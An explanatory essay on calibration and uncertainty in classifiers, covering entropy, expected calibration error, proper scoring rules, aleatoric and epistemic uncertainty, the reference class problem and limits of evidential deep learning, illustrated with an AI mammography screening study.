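# Accuracy and uncertainty in model calibration: why uncertainty has no ground truth, and whether the substitute can be gamed

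## What do accuracy, certainty and calibration mean for a model?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model attaches to its predictions match how often those predictions turn out right. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70 per cent of the days for which it gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. The same idea applies to classifiers, which sort an input such as a photograph or a medical scan into one of several classes, because most classifiers output a probability for each class. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, ask that a model be accurate when it is certain and show high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong.

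This matters in breast cancer screening. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a test by Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues. Their AI model gives every mammogram a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty is low, the model alone decides whether to clear the woman or recall her for further tests. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the exam, as they would have without the model.

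The team had 41,469 past exams from Utrecht. They chose the cut-offs on one half and tested the strategy on the other. The model counted as certain on 38 per cent of exams, and the cancer detection rate was almost the same as with radiologists alone (6.6 per 1,000 exams, against 6.7). The model's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, was better on the certain exams (0.96) than on the rest (0.87). Two women with cancer whom the model alone would have cleared had uncertainty scores of 0.86 and 0.98, so radiologists would have seen their scans. A third, aged 52, had a score of 0.57, low enough to count as certain, so the strategy would have missed her cancer. These were old exams, so the result didn't affect anyone's care.

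### From probabilities to "certain" and "uncertain"

For each input, a classifier outputs one probability per class. These probabilities sum to 1 and form the predictive distribution. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. The answer is accurate if it matches the label, which is the class recorded as correct in the data.

Confidence ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. A common uncertainty score that takes the whole distribution into account is entropy:

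H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k and the sum runs over all classes. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. In a task with two classes, a confidence of 0.9 gives

H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats

and a confidence of 0.6 gives

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67 nats.

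For two classes, the maximum entropy is ln 2, about 0.69. A prediction with confidence 0.6 has an entropy of about 0.67, close to that of a coin toss.

With two classes, higher confidence always means lower entropy. With three or more, the two measures can rank predictions differently. The distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has 0.95. The second has both higher confidence and higher uncertainty, because the first rules out one class.

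Entropy is a matter of degree, so sorting predictions into certain and uncertain requires a threshold. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) discusses a cancer classifier that abstains and refers the case to a medical professional when its uncertainty passes a threshold. In a two-class task, a threshold of 0.5 nats corresponds to a confidence of about 0.8, so the prediction at 0.9 would be certain and the one at 0.6 uncertain. At 0.3 nats both would be uncertain, and at 0.7 nats every possible two-class prediction would be certain. The predictive distribution doesn't determine the threshold, so someone has to choose it, ideally by weighing the doctor's time against the harm from errors that no doctor sees.

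### Calibration and its measurement

A threshold on uncertainty works as long as the model ranks its predictions sensibly, but many uses also depend on the numbers themselves. Suppose, as Bhatt and colleagues do, that a missed cancer is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the probability of cancer is p and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, reporting "healthy" has an expected harm of 100p and reporting "cancer" has an expected harm of 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/101, so the model should report cancer whenever p is above about 1 per cent. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 per cent to a group of patients of whom 5 per cent are ill, it will report "healthy" for all of them when it should report "cancer", even if it ranks patients perfectly.

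Calibration is the condition that the numbers mean what they appear to mean. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write Ŷ for the model's answer, P̂ for its confidence and Y for the true class. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. This definition covers only the class the model chose. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also gives a stricter one, which requires the stated probability of every class to match that class's frequency among inputs with the same predictive distribution. Most practical work uses the weaker definition.

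No finite dataset can confirm either condition exactly, since confidence varies continuously and few predictions share precisely the same value. The usual workaround is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

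ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy of bin m − average confidence of bin m|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Here is a made-up example of 20 predictions in a two-class task, 8 of them with confidence 0.6 and 12 with confidence 0.9.

| Bin | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 8 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
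| 0.75 to 1 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Nearly all of it comes from the upper bin, where the model is overconfident. A user would expect one in ten of those answers to be wrong, but one in four would be. In the lower bin the model is slightly underconfident. In the cancer setting, overconfidence leads people to act on unreliable predictions, while underconfidence leads doctors to check answers that were already right.

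Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much worse calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. This well-known finding is now partly out of date. In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

A model can be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example if it gives every patient the same probability of having a disease, equal to the overall rate. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore describes the aim of forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration. A sharp forecast concentrates its probability on few outcomes.

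### Scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a forecast with the outcome and returns a single number, so it can reward calibration and sharpness together. The two standard rules are the Brier score and the log loss. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and a forecast probability p, the Brier score is (p − y)². The log loss is −ln of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. If a model forecasts 0.9 and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.01 and its log loss is 0.11. If the event does not happen, they are 0.81 and 2.30. Log loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite when the forecast gave the actual outcome zero probability.

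Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace this line of work to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His score has that property, and the proof is short. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the reported one. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

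The forecaster cannot change the second term, q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting any probability other than the true one gives a worse score on average.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. (Some texts, including *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), use "proper" for the strict version.) The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so. If the true probability of an event is 0.75, reports of 0.51, 0.75 and 0.99 all lead to the same answer and get the same accuracy, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0.75. The absolute error |p − y| looks reasonable but is improper. With the same true probability, a report of 0.75 has an expected error of 0.375 and a report of 1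 has an expected error of only 0.25, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The 20 predictions in the table show that a strictly proper score responds to miscalibration. Their average Brier score is 0.220 and their average log loss is 0.66. If the model had given the same answers, with the same six errors, but reported confidences that matched the accuracy of each bin (0.625 and 0.75 instead of 0.6 and 0.9), the averages would have fallen to 0.206 and 0.60.

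Propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities score best on average, so an honest forecast can still score badly on a particular day. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice of score still matters.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that the entropy of a predictive distribution equals the average log loss the model would incur if its probabilities were correct. For a prediction with confidence 0.9, that is 0.33 nats, but the 12 such predictions in the table had an average log loss of 0.65, about twice as much. Entropy is computed from the model's output alone, so it is too low when the output is overconfident.

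### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model's uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data of the same kind one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of 0.5 in both cases, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. A dictionary would show that "kichwa" means head, but no number of earlier flips would reveal how a fair coin will land next.

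*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) defines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in terms of loss. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that remains even when a learner knows the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the extra expected loss from not knowing them. Under log loss, someone who learns that the coin is fair still has an expected loss of 0.69 nats on the next flip, while someone who learns the meaning of "kichwa" has an expected loss of zero when asked what it means.

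The words "of the same kind" matter because the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty moves when the information in the input changes. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when the model is given one feature of each object but separate cleanly when it is given a second. More data with only the first feature would not remove that overlap. Researchers also use "aleatoric" loosely. Bickford Smith and colleagues found it applied both to the noise in the data and to a model's estimate of that noise, which can be far off.

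Predictive entropy combines the two sources of uncertainty, so you can't tell from the number alone which one is responsible. In the Dutch screening study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score. Dense tissue may hide tumours on a mammogram, in which case a different kind of scan would help but training on more mammograms would not. Or the training data may have included too few of these women, and adding more of their mammograms would help. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to call a radiologist, but it matters a great deal when trying to improve the model.

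Neither kind of uncertainty can be checked against a label, as a model's answer can. The 52-year-old woman's final diagnosis was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer, so "normal" was the wrong answer for her scan. The model also gave that scan an uncertainty score of 0.57, but nothing in her medical record shows what the score should have been. Krishnan and Tickoo call uncertainty calibration a challenging problem because uncertainty has no ground truth, and they propose using the agreement between accuracy and uncertainty as a substitute.

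## Why is there no correct value to check an uncertainty against?

To know what that scan's uncertainty score should have been, someone would need to know how probable cancer was, given what the scan showed. This is the true conditional probability: the probability of an outcome given exactly the information in the input. With it, the check would be easy. If a model gave a patient a 10 per cent chance of illness and the true probability was 30 per cent, the model's entropy would be 0.33 nats and the correct entropy 0.61. The argument that ordinary data can't supply the true probability has four premises:

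1. Each input normally comes with one outcome.
2. One outcome is compatible with every probability strictly between 0 and 1.
3. A frequency could reveal a probability, but a frequency needs a group of cases.
4. Nothing in the data determines which group a particular case belongs to.

A woman who has a mammogram either has cancer or doesn't. If she does, the probability wasn't 0, but it could have been 0.02 or 0.98. Her diagnosis is evidence for the higher value, since cancer is 49 times as likely at 0.98 as at 0.02. But the probability that best fits a single outcome is always 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so one outcome is a poor guide to probabilities in between.

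The same difficulty affects training. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that each label a model learns from is a single random draw, which is too little to infer the probability behind it. The model would have learned different probabilities if chance had given the same people different labels, and the paper calls this uncertainty "regret".

We can't rerun a patient's year the way we can toss a coin again to check its probability of heads, so we have to use other patients in place of repeats.

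### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a unique medical record, and 300 of them fall ill within a year. In world A, every patient had a risk of 0.3. In world B, 300 patients had a risk of 1 and the other 700 had a risk of 0, because something in each record determined the outcome in advance.

One outcome per patient cannot tell these worlds apart. Imagine that nature first assigns each patient a risk q, independently of the other patients, and then decides with probability q whether that patient falls ill. Before anyone knows q, the probability of illness is the average value of q:

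P(ill) = E[q] = 0.3

In world A, each patient's risk q is 0.3. In world B, q is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. Either way, each patient falls ill with probability 0.3, independently of the rest, so any pattern of outcomes has the same probability in both worlds. The same holds if half the patients have a risk of 0.1 and half a risk of 0.5. Adding patients doesn't help distinguish these cases as long as each has a new record.

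A second outcome for each record would help tell the two worlds apart. If each record described two people, both would fall ill in 9 per cent of pairs in world A, and exactly one would in 42 per cent. In world B, both would fall ill in 30 per cent of pairs, and neither would in the rest. Researchers can sometimes collect repeated labels for one input, or simulate a world whose probabilities they set themselves, but most datasets have neither repeated labels nor known probabilities.

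Without repeats, we have to assume something about how risk varies with the record. If risk changes slowly with age and blood pressure, patients who are similar in both are approximate repeats of each other. If about 30 per cent of the patients in every such group fall ill, we can then rule out world B, because it would require risk to jump between 0 and 1 among nearly identical people.

Data can also count against world A, for instance if all 300 ill patients turn out to carry the same gene variant. But failing to find a pattern doesn't establish world A. Because every record is unique, some rule always separates the ill from the healthy, even if that rule is just a list of the ill patients' names. Most such rules would fail on new patients, but nobody can test them all.

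A model that reports 0.3 for every patient is perfectly calibrated in both worlds. Its entropy of 0.61 nats is right in world A, but in world B the correct entropy is zero for every patient. Calibration therefore can't show whether the model's uncertainty is right for any one patient.

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews evidence that valid predictive methods can give the same patient very different risks. It also shows that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the individuals in a population.

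### The reference class problem

Philosophers have long called the fourth premise the reference class problem. Any individual belongs to many groups, the frequency of the outcome differs between them, and it isn't clear which frequency applies. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) traces the problem to John Venn's work of 1866 and to Hans Reichenbach, who advised using the most specific class for which there are reliable data.

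That advice often fails to pick out a single class. Roth and Tolbert quote a version of a well-known legal example about people entering a rodeo without paying. Of everyone there, 99 per cent failed to pay, compared with 10 per cent of the former boy scouts and 33 per cent of the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout at the rodeo. The most specific class contains only him, so it offers no frequency for estimating how likely he is to have failed to pay, and neither the Canadians nor the former boy scouts are a more specific class than the other.

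The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter test, that a proper reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it changes the frequency. The 1,000 patients form such a class in world A but not in world B. But Roth and Tolbert note that no finite dataset can show that a class meets this requirement, because it covers every possible division.

More detail about each person makes the problem worse. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer might match Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, then add his diet, exercise and alcohol intake. If the frequency of death in the matching group approached a fixed value as details were added, that value would be a natural candidate for Sam's own risk. Dawid sees no clear reason why it should and little evidence that it does.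 Such evidence would be hard to get, because adding details shrinks the group until only Sam is left.

Oliver Buchholz has argued that neural networks may escape this problem in some cases, because they can learn from thousands of features without overfitting and without anyone having to pick a group. Roth and Tolbert disagree. In their view, training a model amounts to finding groupings automatically, and equally accurate networks often disagree about the same individuals. I see no way around that evidence in the patient example either, because a network that outputs 0.3 for a patient has in effect pooled that patient with others.

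Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the difficulty affects other interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines it as frequency.

### Does a true value exist at all?

So far the true probability has been something real but hidden. Whether it exists depends on what a probability is.

On one view, the correct value is an objective chance, or propensity, which is a physical tendency of this coin to land heads on this toss. Karl Popper championed the idea in 1959. It gives every case its own correct value and explains why frequencies are stable when conditions stay the same. *The propensity theory* (2007), which restates the view in terms of causes and decisions, also claims to solve the reference class problem.

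Dawid finds little guidance on how to assess a propensity except by looking at frequencies, and a frequency can differ from the chance on a given occasion. His example is an urn that holds one red ball and one green ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2, but the long-run share of red draws is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The pass rate of a student whose confidence rises with each pass and falls with each failure might behave similarly.

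A stricter view allows only probabilities of 0 and 1. When a radiologist reads a mammogram, the cancer is already there or it isn't. Even a coin toss might be perfectly predictable to someone who knew enough about the coin, the thumb and the air, quantum effects aside. This view may be right as physics, but it is useless as a standard for models, because the correct uncertainty would always be zero and a doctor who admitted any doubt would be making an error.

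Machine learning mostly relies on a third idea, that a probability is relative to information. The true conditional probability is then the probability given this scan, regardless of what a biopsy would reveal. Dawid shows that frequencies constrain such probabilities. If two weather forecasters use the same fixed body of information, and both are calibrated on every set of days that one could pick out in advance with it, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the days go on.

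This is a strong result, but it holds only in the limit. Either forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass, so the result doesn't determine the correct forecast for tomorrow. No method can guarantee such forecasts for every possible sequence of weather.

The correct value also depends on how much the forecaster knows. On the days when the first forecaster correctly gives 0.4, one who also knows the temperature and wind speed might correctly give 0.1 on some and 0.8 on others, as long as the forecasts for those days average 0.4. Worlds A and B are related in the same way, since 0.3 is the average of 300 ones and 700 zeros.

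The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti denied that objective probabilities exist. For him, a probability is a person's degree of belief, shown by the odds at which that person would bet, so there is no unknown true value to check a forecast against. He could still explain why people talk about a coin's "unknown probability" of heads, which he took to be the unknown share of heads in the long run. Suppose someone's beliefs about a sequence of tosses are exchangeable, which means that the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. De Finetti proved in 1937 that this person must expect the share of heads to settle at some limit p and, on learning p, would treat every toss as independent with probability p of heads.

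Exchangeability is a judgement, though, and it depends on what the person judging knows. Someone who knows nothing about the individual patients can treat all 1,000 as exchangeable, and 0.3 is then the right belief about each, but they usually can't do this after reading the patients' records.

An obvious objection to de Finetti is that a patient wants to know the risk and has no reason to care about a stranger's betting odds. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that replacing propensities with degrees of belief still leaves the problem of which objective facts should constrain those beliefs. Dawid, who leans towards de Finetti's side, would look at the forecaster's track record. If their probabilities have matched the outcomes across many suitable groups, others have some reason to trust the next one. He refuses to be judged on how close his forecasts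 come to objective individual risks, because nobody knows those risks and, he adds, "there are no such things!"

The label can also be a degree of belief. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) uses this approach for datasets whose labels are probabilities, such as 0.7, instead of yes or no. The model then has a value to match for every input, but matching it shows only that the model agrees with whoever supplied the label.

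### What more data cannot settle

Even if true probabilities exist, we can learn only so much about them without further assumptions. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A 90 per cent confidence interval is a range, computed from data, that contains the true value at least 90 per cent of the time.

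Barber assumes that all cases are independent draws from one population and that the probability of any exact record recurring is zero, which is true if the record includes any continuous measurement. Barber assumes nothing about how risk varies with the record. The interval's 90 per cent guarantee must hold whatever the population is like, but only on average over new patients, not for each one.

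Barber proves that any such interval must also contain the patient's actual outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90 per cent of the time. In world A the interval has to contain 0.3, and in world B it has to contain 0 for the healthy patients and 1 for the ill ones. The data look the same in both worlds, so a method that works in both has to produce intervals wide enough for both. With 30 per cent of patients ill, the interval has to contain 0 at least 86 per cent of the time and 1 at least 67 per cent of the time.

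If every patient has the same risk t, no greater than one half, and the interval may miss with probability α, where α is less than t, the expected length is at least

1 − α / (2t).

For t = 0.3 and α = 0.1, this is 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula doesn't include the number of patients, so adding more would not improve the guarantee.

A model can still make good estimates under the theorem. It might report 0.3 for every patient in world A and be exactly right. But the theorem rules out a narrow interval around that 0.3 with a guarantee that holds without assumptions.

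Assumptions can allow more precision, but the guarantee no longer holds if they are false. Suppose risk can't change faster than some fixed rate as the features change. A method that averages over the most similar patients then has a typical error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of patients and d the number of features. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4,000 times as much with ten. Barber notes that the error can shrink faster if the data really vary in fewer dimensions.

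Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how much repetition is enough. Let n be the sample size and M the number of distinct inputs needed to cover most of the population. If M is much larger than n², almost no input occurs twice in the sample, and the intervals stay wide. If M is much smaller than n², they can become narrow as the data grow. With 1,000 patients, the dividing line is around a million distinct records. If there were 10,000 equally common records, about 50 pairs of patients would share one, but if there were a billion, almost certainly no pair would.

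Narrow intervals are possible even when most records never appear in the sample. Lee and Barber start with a model's predictions, use the repeated records to estimate how far those predictions are from the truth on average, and then put an interval of the same width around every prediction. The repeats measure the model's overall error, but no one observes the risk of a particular patient. Photographs and scans rarely repeat exactly, so this method can't be used for them.

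### Learning without seeing the truth

A model can still learn true probabilities that nobody observes, because the Brier score and log loss are strictly proper.

*Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) spells out the step from labels to probabilities. Each label is a 1 for the class that occurred and a 0 for every other class. Averaged over the outcomes that could have occurred for the same input, those ones and zeros become the true class probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability q and reported probability p, the expected log loss is therefore

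−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of the true distribution, the loss that no forecaster can avoid. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from reporting p instead of q, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Training that lowers the average loss on new cases therefore brings the reported probabilities closer to the true ones, as measured by this divergence.

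With enough data, a flexible enough model and successful training, the reports can converge on the truth. The model has to be scored on new cases, because it could get a perfect score on the original 1,000 patients by memorising which 300 fell ill. Barber's theorem allows the reports to converge, but it means that nobody can tell how close they are to the truth without making assumptions.

Scores can also show which of two models is nearer the truth, because the unavoidable part is the same for both and subtracting one score from the other cancels it. Suppose one model reports 0.3 for every patient and another reports 0.5. The table splits each model's average Brier score into the unavoidable part and the part a better forecast could remove.

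| Report for every patient | Brier score | Avoidable in world A | Unavoidable in world A | Avoidable in world B | Unavoidable in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first model scores 0.04 better in both worlds, so we can choose it without knowing which world is real. But such comparisons depend on which labels happened to occur, as Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench*, so the test set has to be large enough. In this example, the standard error of the difference is about 0.006 with 1,000 patients, but about 0.04 with 20, which is as large as the difference itself.

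Disagreement between models can also show that at least one of them is inaccurate. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, call individual probabilities "fundamentally unknowable" but show that people can still contest them. Suppose one model assigns each of 2,000 patients a risk of 0.4 and another assigns each of them 0.2. If 700 of them fall ill, the rate is 0.35, and the second model is off by 0.15 on average. Whatever the rate had been, at least one model would have been off by 0.1 or more.

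Correcting the failed model lowers its Brier score. Because that score can't fall below zero, the process soon ends, leaving two models that rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that, ignoring constant factors, about 34,000 cases would bring two reasonably good models within 0.05 of each other on 95 per cent of people. But models that agree can still be wrong. In world B, two models that both report 0.3 for everyone agree perfectly and are wrong about every patient.

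None of this verifies an individual prediction. If a patient in world A falls ill, as 30 per cent do, the report of 0.3 gets a worse Brier score (0.49) than the report of 0.5 (0.25), although 0.3 was exactly right. A model could instead report a second-order distribution, a spread of possible probabilities for one patient, but a single outcome doesn't reveal the correct spread either.

Scores also don't show how much of a loss is irreducible. Dai and colleagues note that the expected log loss combines a model's own error with the uncertainty of the task, and that the share of each is unknown without the true probabilities. The model that reports 0.3 for everyone has an average log loss of 0.61 nats in both worlds. In world A no model could do better with the same records, but in world B a better model could reduce the loss to zero.

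## Can a model's doubt about its own probabilities be trained or tested?

A model may report a risk of 0.3 because every patient like this one has a risk of 0.3, or because it can't tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. We can't tell which from the number alone, but we can from a second-order distribution, which spreads weight over the possible probabilities.

Suppose you know that one coin is fair and that another is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The probability of heads on one toss is 0.5 for both. But the second-order distribution for the fair coin puts all its weight on 0.5, while the one for the trick coin puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1.

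A standard formula uses this difference to split entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. If p stands for the possible probabilities and p̄ for their average, then

H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + (H(p̄) − E[H(p)]).

E[H(p)] is the aleatoric part, and the expression in brackets is the epistemic part. All 0.69 nats are aleatoric for the fair coin and epistemic for the trick coin, since anyone who saw both sides of the trick coin would know every future result.

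Tossing the same coin twice helps tell the two cases apart. The fair coin lands heads both times with probability 0.25, and the trick coin with probability 0.5. The fair coin gives one head and one tail half the time, and the trick coin never does. But if you toss many different coins only once each, fair coins and trick coins look alike, as worlds A and B did. Most training data have one label per input, so you can't use them to tell how much of a model's uncertainty is epistemic.

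### Three levels of prediction

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, distinguish three levels of prediction.

| Level | Prediction | Example for the trick coin | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A label | Heads | The side that lands up |
| 1 | A probability | 0.5 | The true probability, which nobody observes |
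| 2 | A distribution over probabilities | Half on 0, half on 1 | None |

Level 2, the second-order distribution, describes the model's uncertainty about a coin's probability of heads. It has no correct value because a particular coin has only one such probability. Estimating a distribution normally requires several draws from it, and here each draw would have to be a different probability for the same coin.

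At level 1, a strictly proper score leads a model towards the true probabilities, even though nobody observes them. Bengs and colleagues asked whether a loss could do the same at level 2.

### Why the usual losses fail

A common approach is to average an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. Let θ be a possible probability of heads, and let m and v be the mean and variance of the reported distribution. If y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the average Brier score is

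E[(θ − y)²] = (m − y)² + v.

The variance adds to the loss whatever the outcome, so the best report always has zero variance. The loss is lowest for a model that is certain the coin always lands heads after one toss that lands heads, or certain the probability is 0.7 after 7 heads in 10 tosses. Log loss has the same effect because it is also convex, which means the loss at an average probability is never higher than the average loss.

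Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a good second-order loss. The reported uncertainty should, on average, never grow with more data and should shrink at some point. The report should also approach the true probability as the amount of data grows without limit. They prove that averaging a convex loss fails the first requirement, because the reported uncertainty is zero from the start and so cannot shrink.

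Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, usually λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform one. Bengs and colleagues prove that the resulting loss fails the first requirement if λ is below one bound and the second if λ is above another. In principle, some values in between might work.

For a coin and log loss, a short calculation rules those out too. If a share f of the tosses landed heads, the report with the lowest total loss has a density proportional to

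θ^(f/λ) × (1 − θ)^((1−f)/λ).

The number of tosses doesn't appear in this formula because every toss adds the penalty again, so the data never outweigh it. With λ = 0.1 and f = 0.7, the density is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Bayes' rule gives the same density for 7 heads in 10 tosses if all probabilities were equally plausible beforehand. But the model's density would be just as wide after 7 million heads in 10 million tosses. So no fixed λ above zero meets the second requirement, and λ = 0 fails the first.

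Setting λ to 1 divided by the number of tosses would fix this for a coin, because the report would then follow Bayes' rule. For a patient with a unique record, someone would first have to decide how many other patients count as repeats, which is the reference class problem again.

In the paper's simulations, the reported uncertainty depends heavily on λ. The simulations apply a single penalty to the whole dataset, so the uncertainty does shrink as the tosses accumulate. But after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the report was 4.9 bits with λ = 0.1 and 8.2 bits with λ = 10, out of a maximum of about 10 bits.

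### Why no other loss can work

The 2022 results left open whether a better loss was possible. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extended the idea of a proper scoring rule to level 2. A second-order loss is strictly proper if, for a model whose belief is the distribution Q, reporting Q gives a lower expected loss under Q than reporting anything else.

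Their definition leads quickly to a negative result. Let L(R, y) be any loss that compares a report R with one label y. If the probability of heads is q, the expected loss is qL(R, 1) + (1 − q)L(R, 0). Averaging over the belief Q, whose mean is m, gives

m L(R, 1) + (1 − m) L(R, 0).

The expected loss depends only on the mean of the model's belief, m. A model certain that its coin is fair and a model certain that its coin is a trick coin both have m = 0.5, so every possible report has the same expected loss for both. Any report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, and the loss can't favour the honest report in both cases. This holds for any loss that scores each report against one label at a time.

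The paper's theorem is stronger, and part of it is too strong. It states that a loss can't even be proper if it is almost continuous and is lower exactly when the report gives the observed label a higher average probability. The Brier score of the report's mean is a counterexample, because it meets both conditions and is proper. But this score ignores the spread, so it doesn't reward a model for reporting the spread honestly, and the paper's conclusion that no strictly proper second-order loss seems to exist still holds. The theorem's other case covers losses that are sometimes lower for a flatter report even though it gives the observed label less probability, which a heavy penalty can cause.

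### Evidential deep learning

These results are a problem for evidential deep learning, in which a single neural network outputs a second-order distribution directly. For classification this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which the network specifies with one positive number per class. Larger numbers mean a narrower distribution, and people often read them as amounts of evidence. The best-known version, published by Sensoy and colleagues in 2018, trains the network with the Brier score and a penalty of the kind described above.

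In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extend the criticism to models that predict quantities and counts, and conclude that the epistemic uncertainty from these methods is relative and not absolute. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) point out that this uncertainty doesn't vanish even with infinite data, as in the coin calculation. They also find that the methods can still do well on practical tasks, and argue that the methods work more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

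Defenders of evidential deep learning accept much of this criticism. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) presents a model that uses clicks to estimate how relevant search results are. It relies on an argument by Meinert and colleagues that evidential deep learning is a useful heuristic and shouldn't be treated as an exact measurement. The paper acknowledges that its own training doesn't, in theory, produce a distribution of the right shape.

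This is a reasonable defence if the only aim is to rank inputs, for example to send the least familiar scans to a radiologist. Someone still has to test the ranking on each task, because the loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. The defence doesn't justify reading the spread to mean that a patient's risk is 95 per cent likely to be between 0.2 and 0.4.

Bengs and colleagues suggest that learning at level 2 has to be Bayesian, meaning it starts from a prior distribution and updates it. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) recasts the evidential approach in Bayesian terms. But a Bayesian model can be confidently wrong if its prior rules out the truth. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method. Even with plenty of data, it gave low uncertainty estimates for probabilities that were wrong, and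 so did an ensemble of neural networks.

### A test that needs only one label

One label per input might still be enough to test a second-order distribution that a model has already produced. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a condition for yes-or-no outcomes called epistemic calibration. A model meets this condition if, for each second-order distribution it produces, the share of positive outcomes among the inputs given that distribution equals the distribution's mean.

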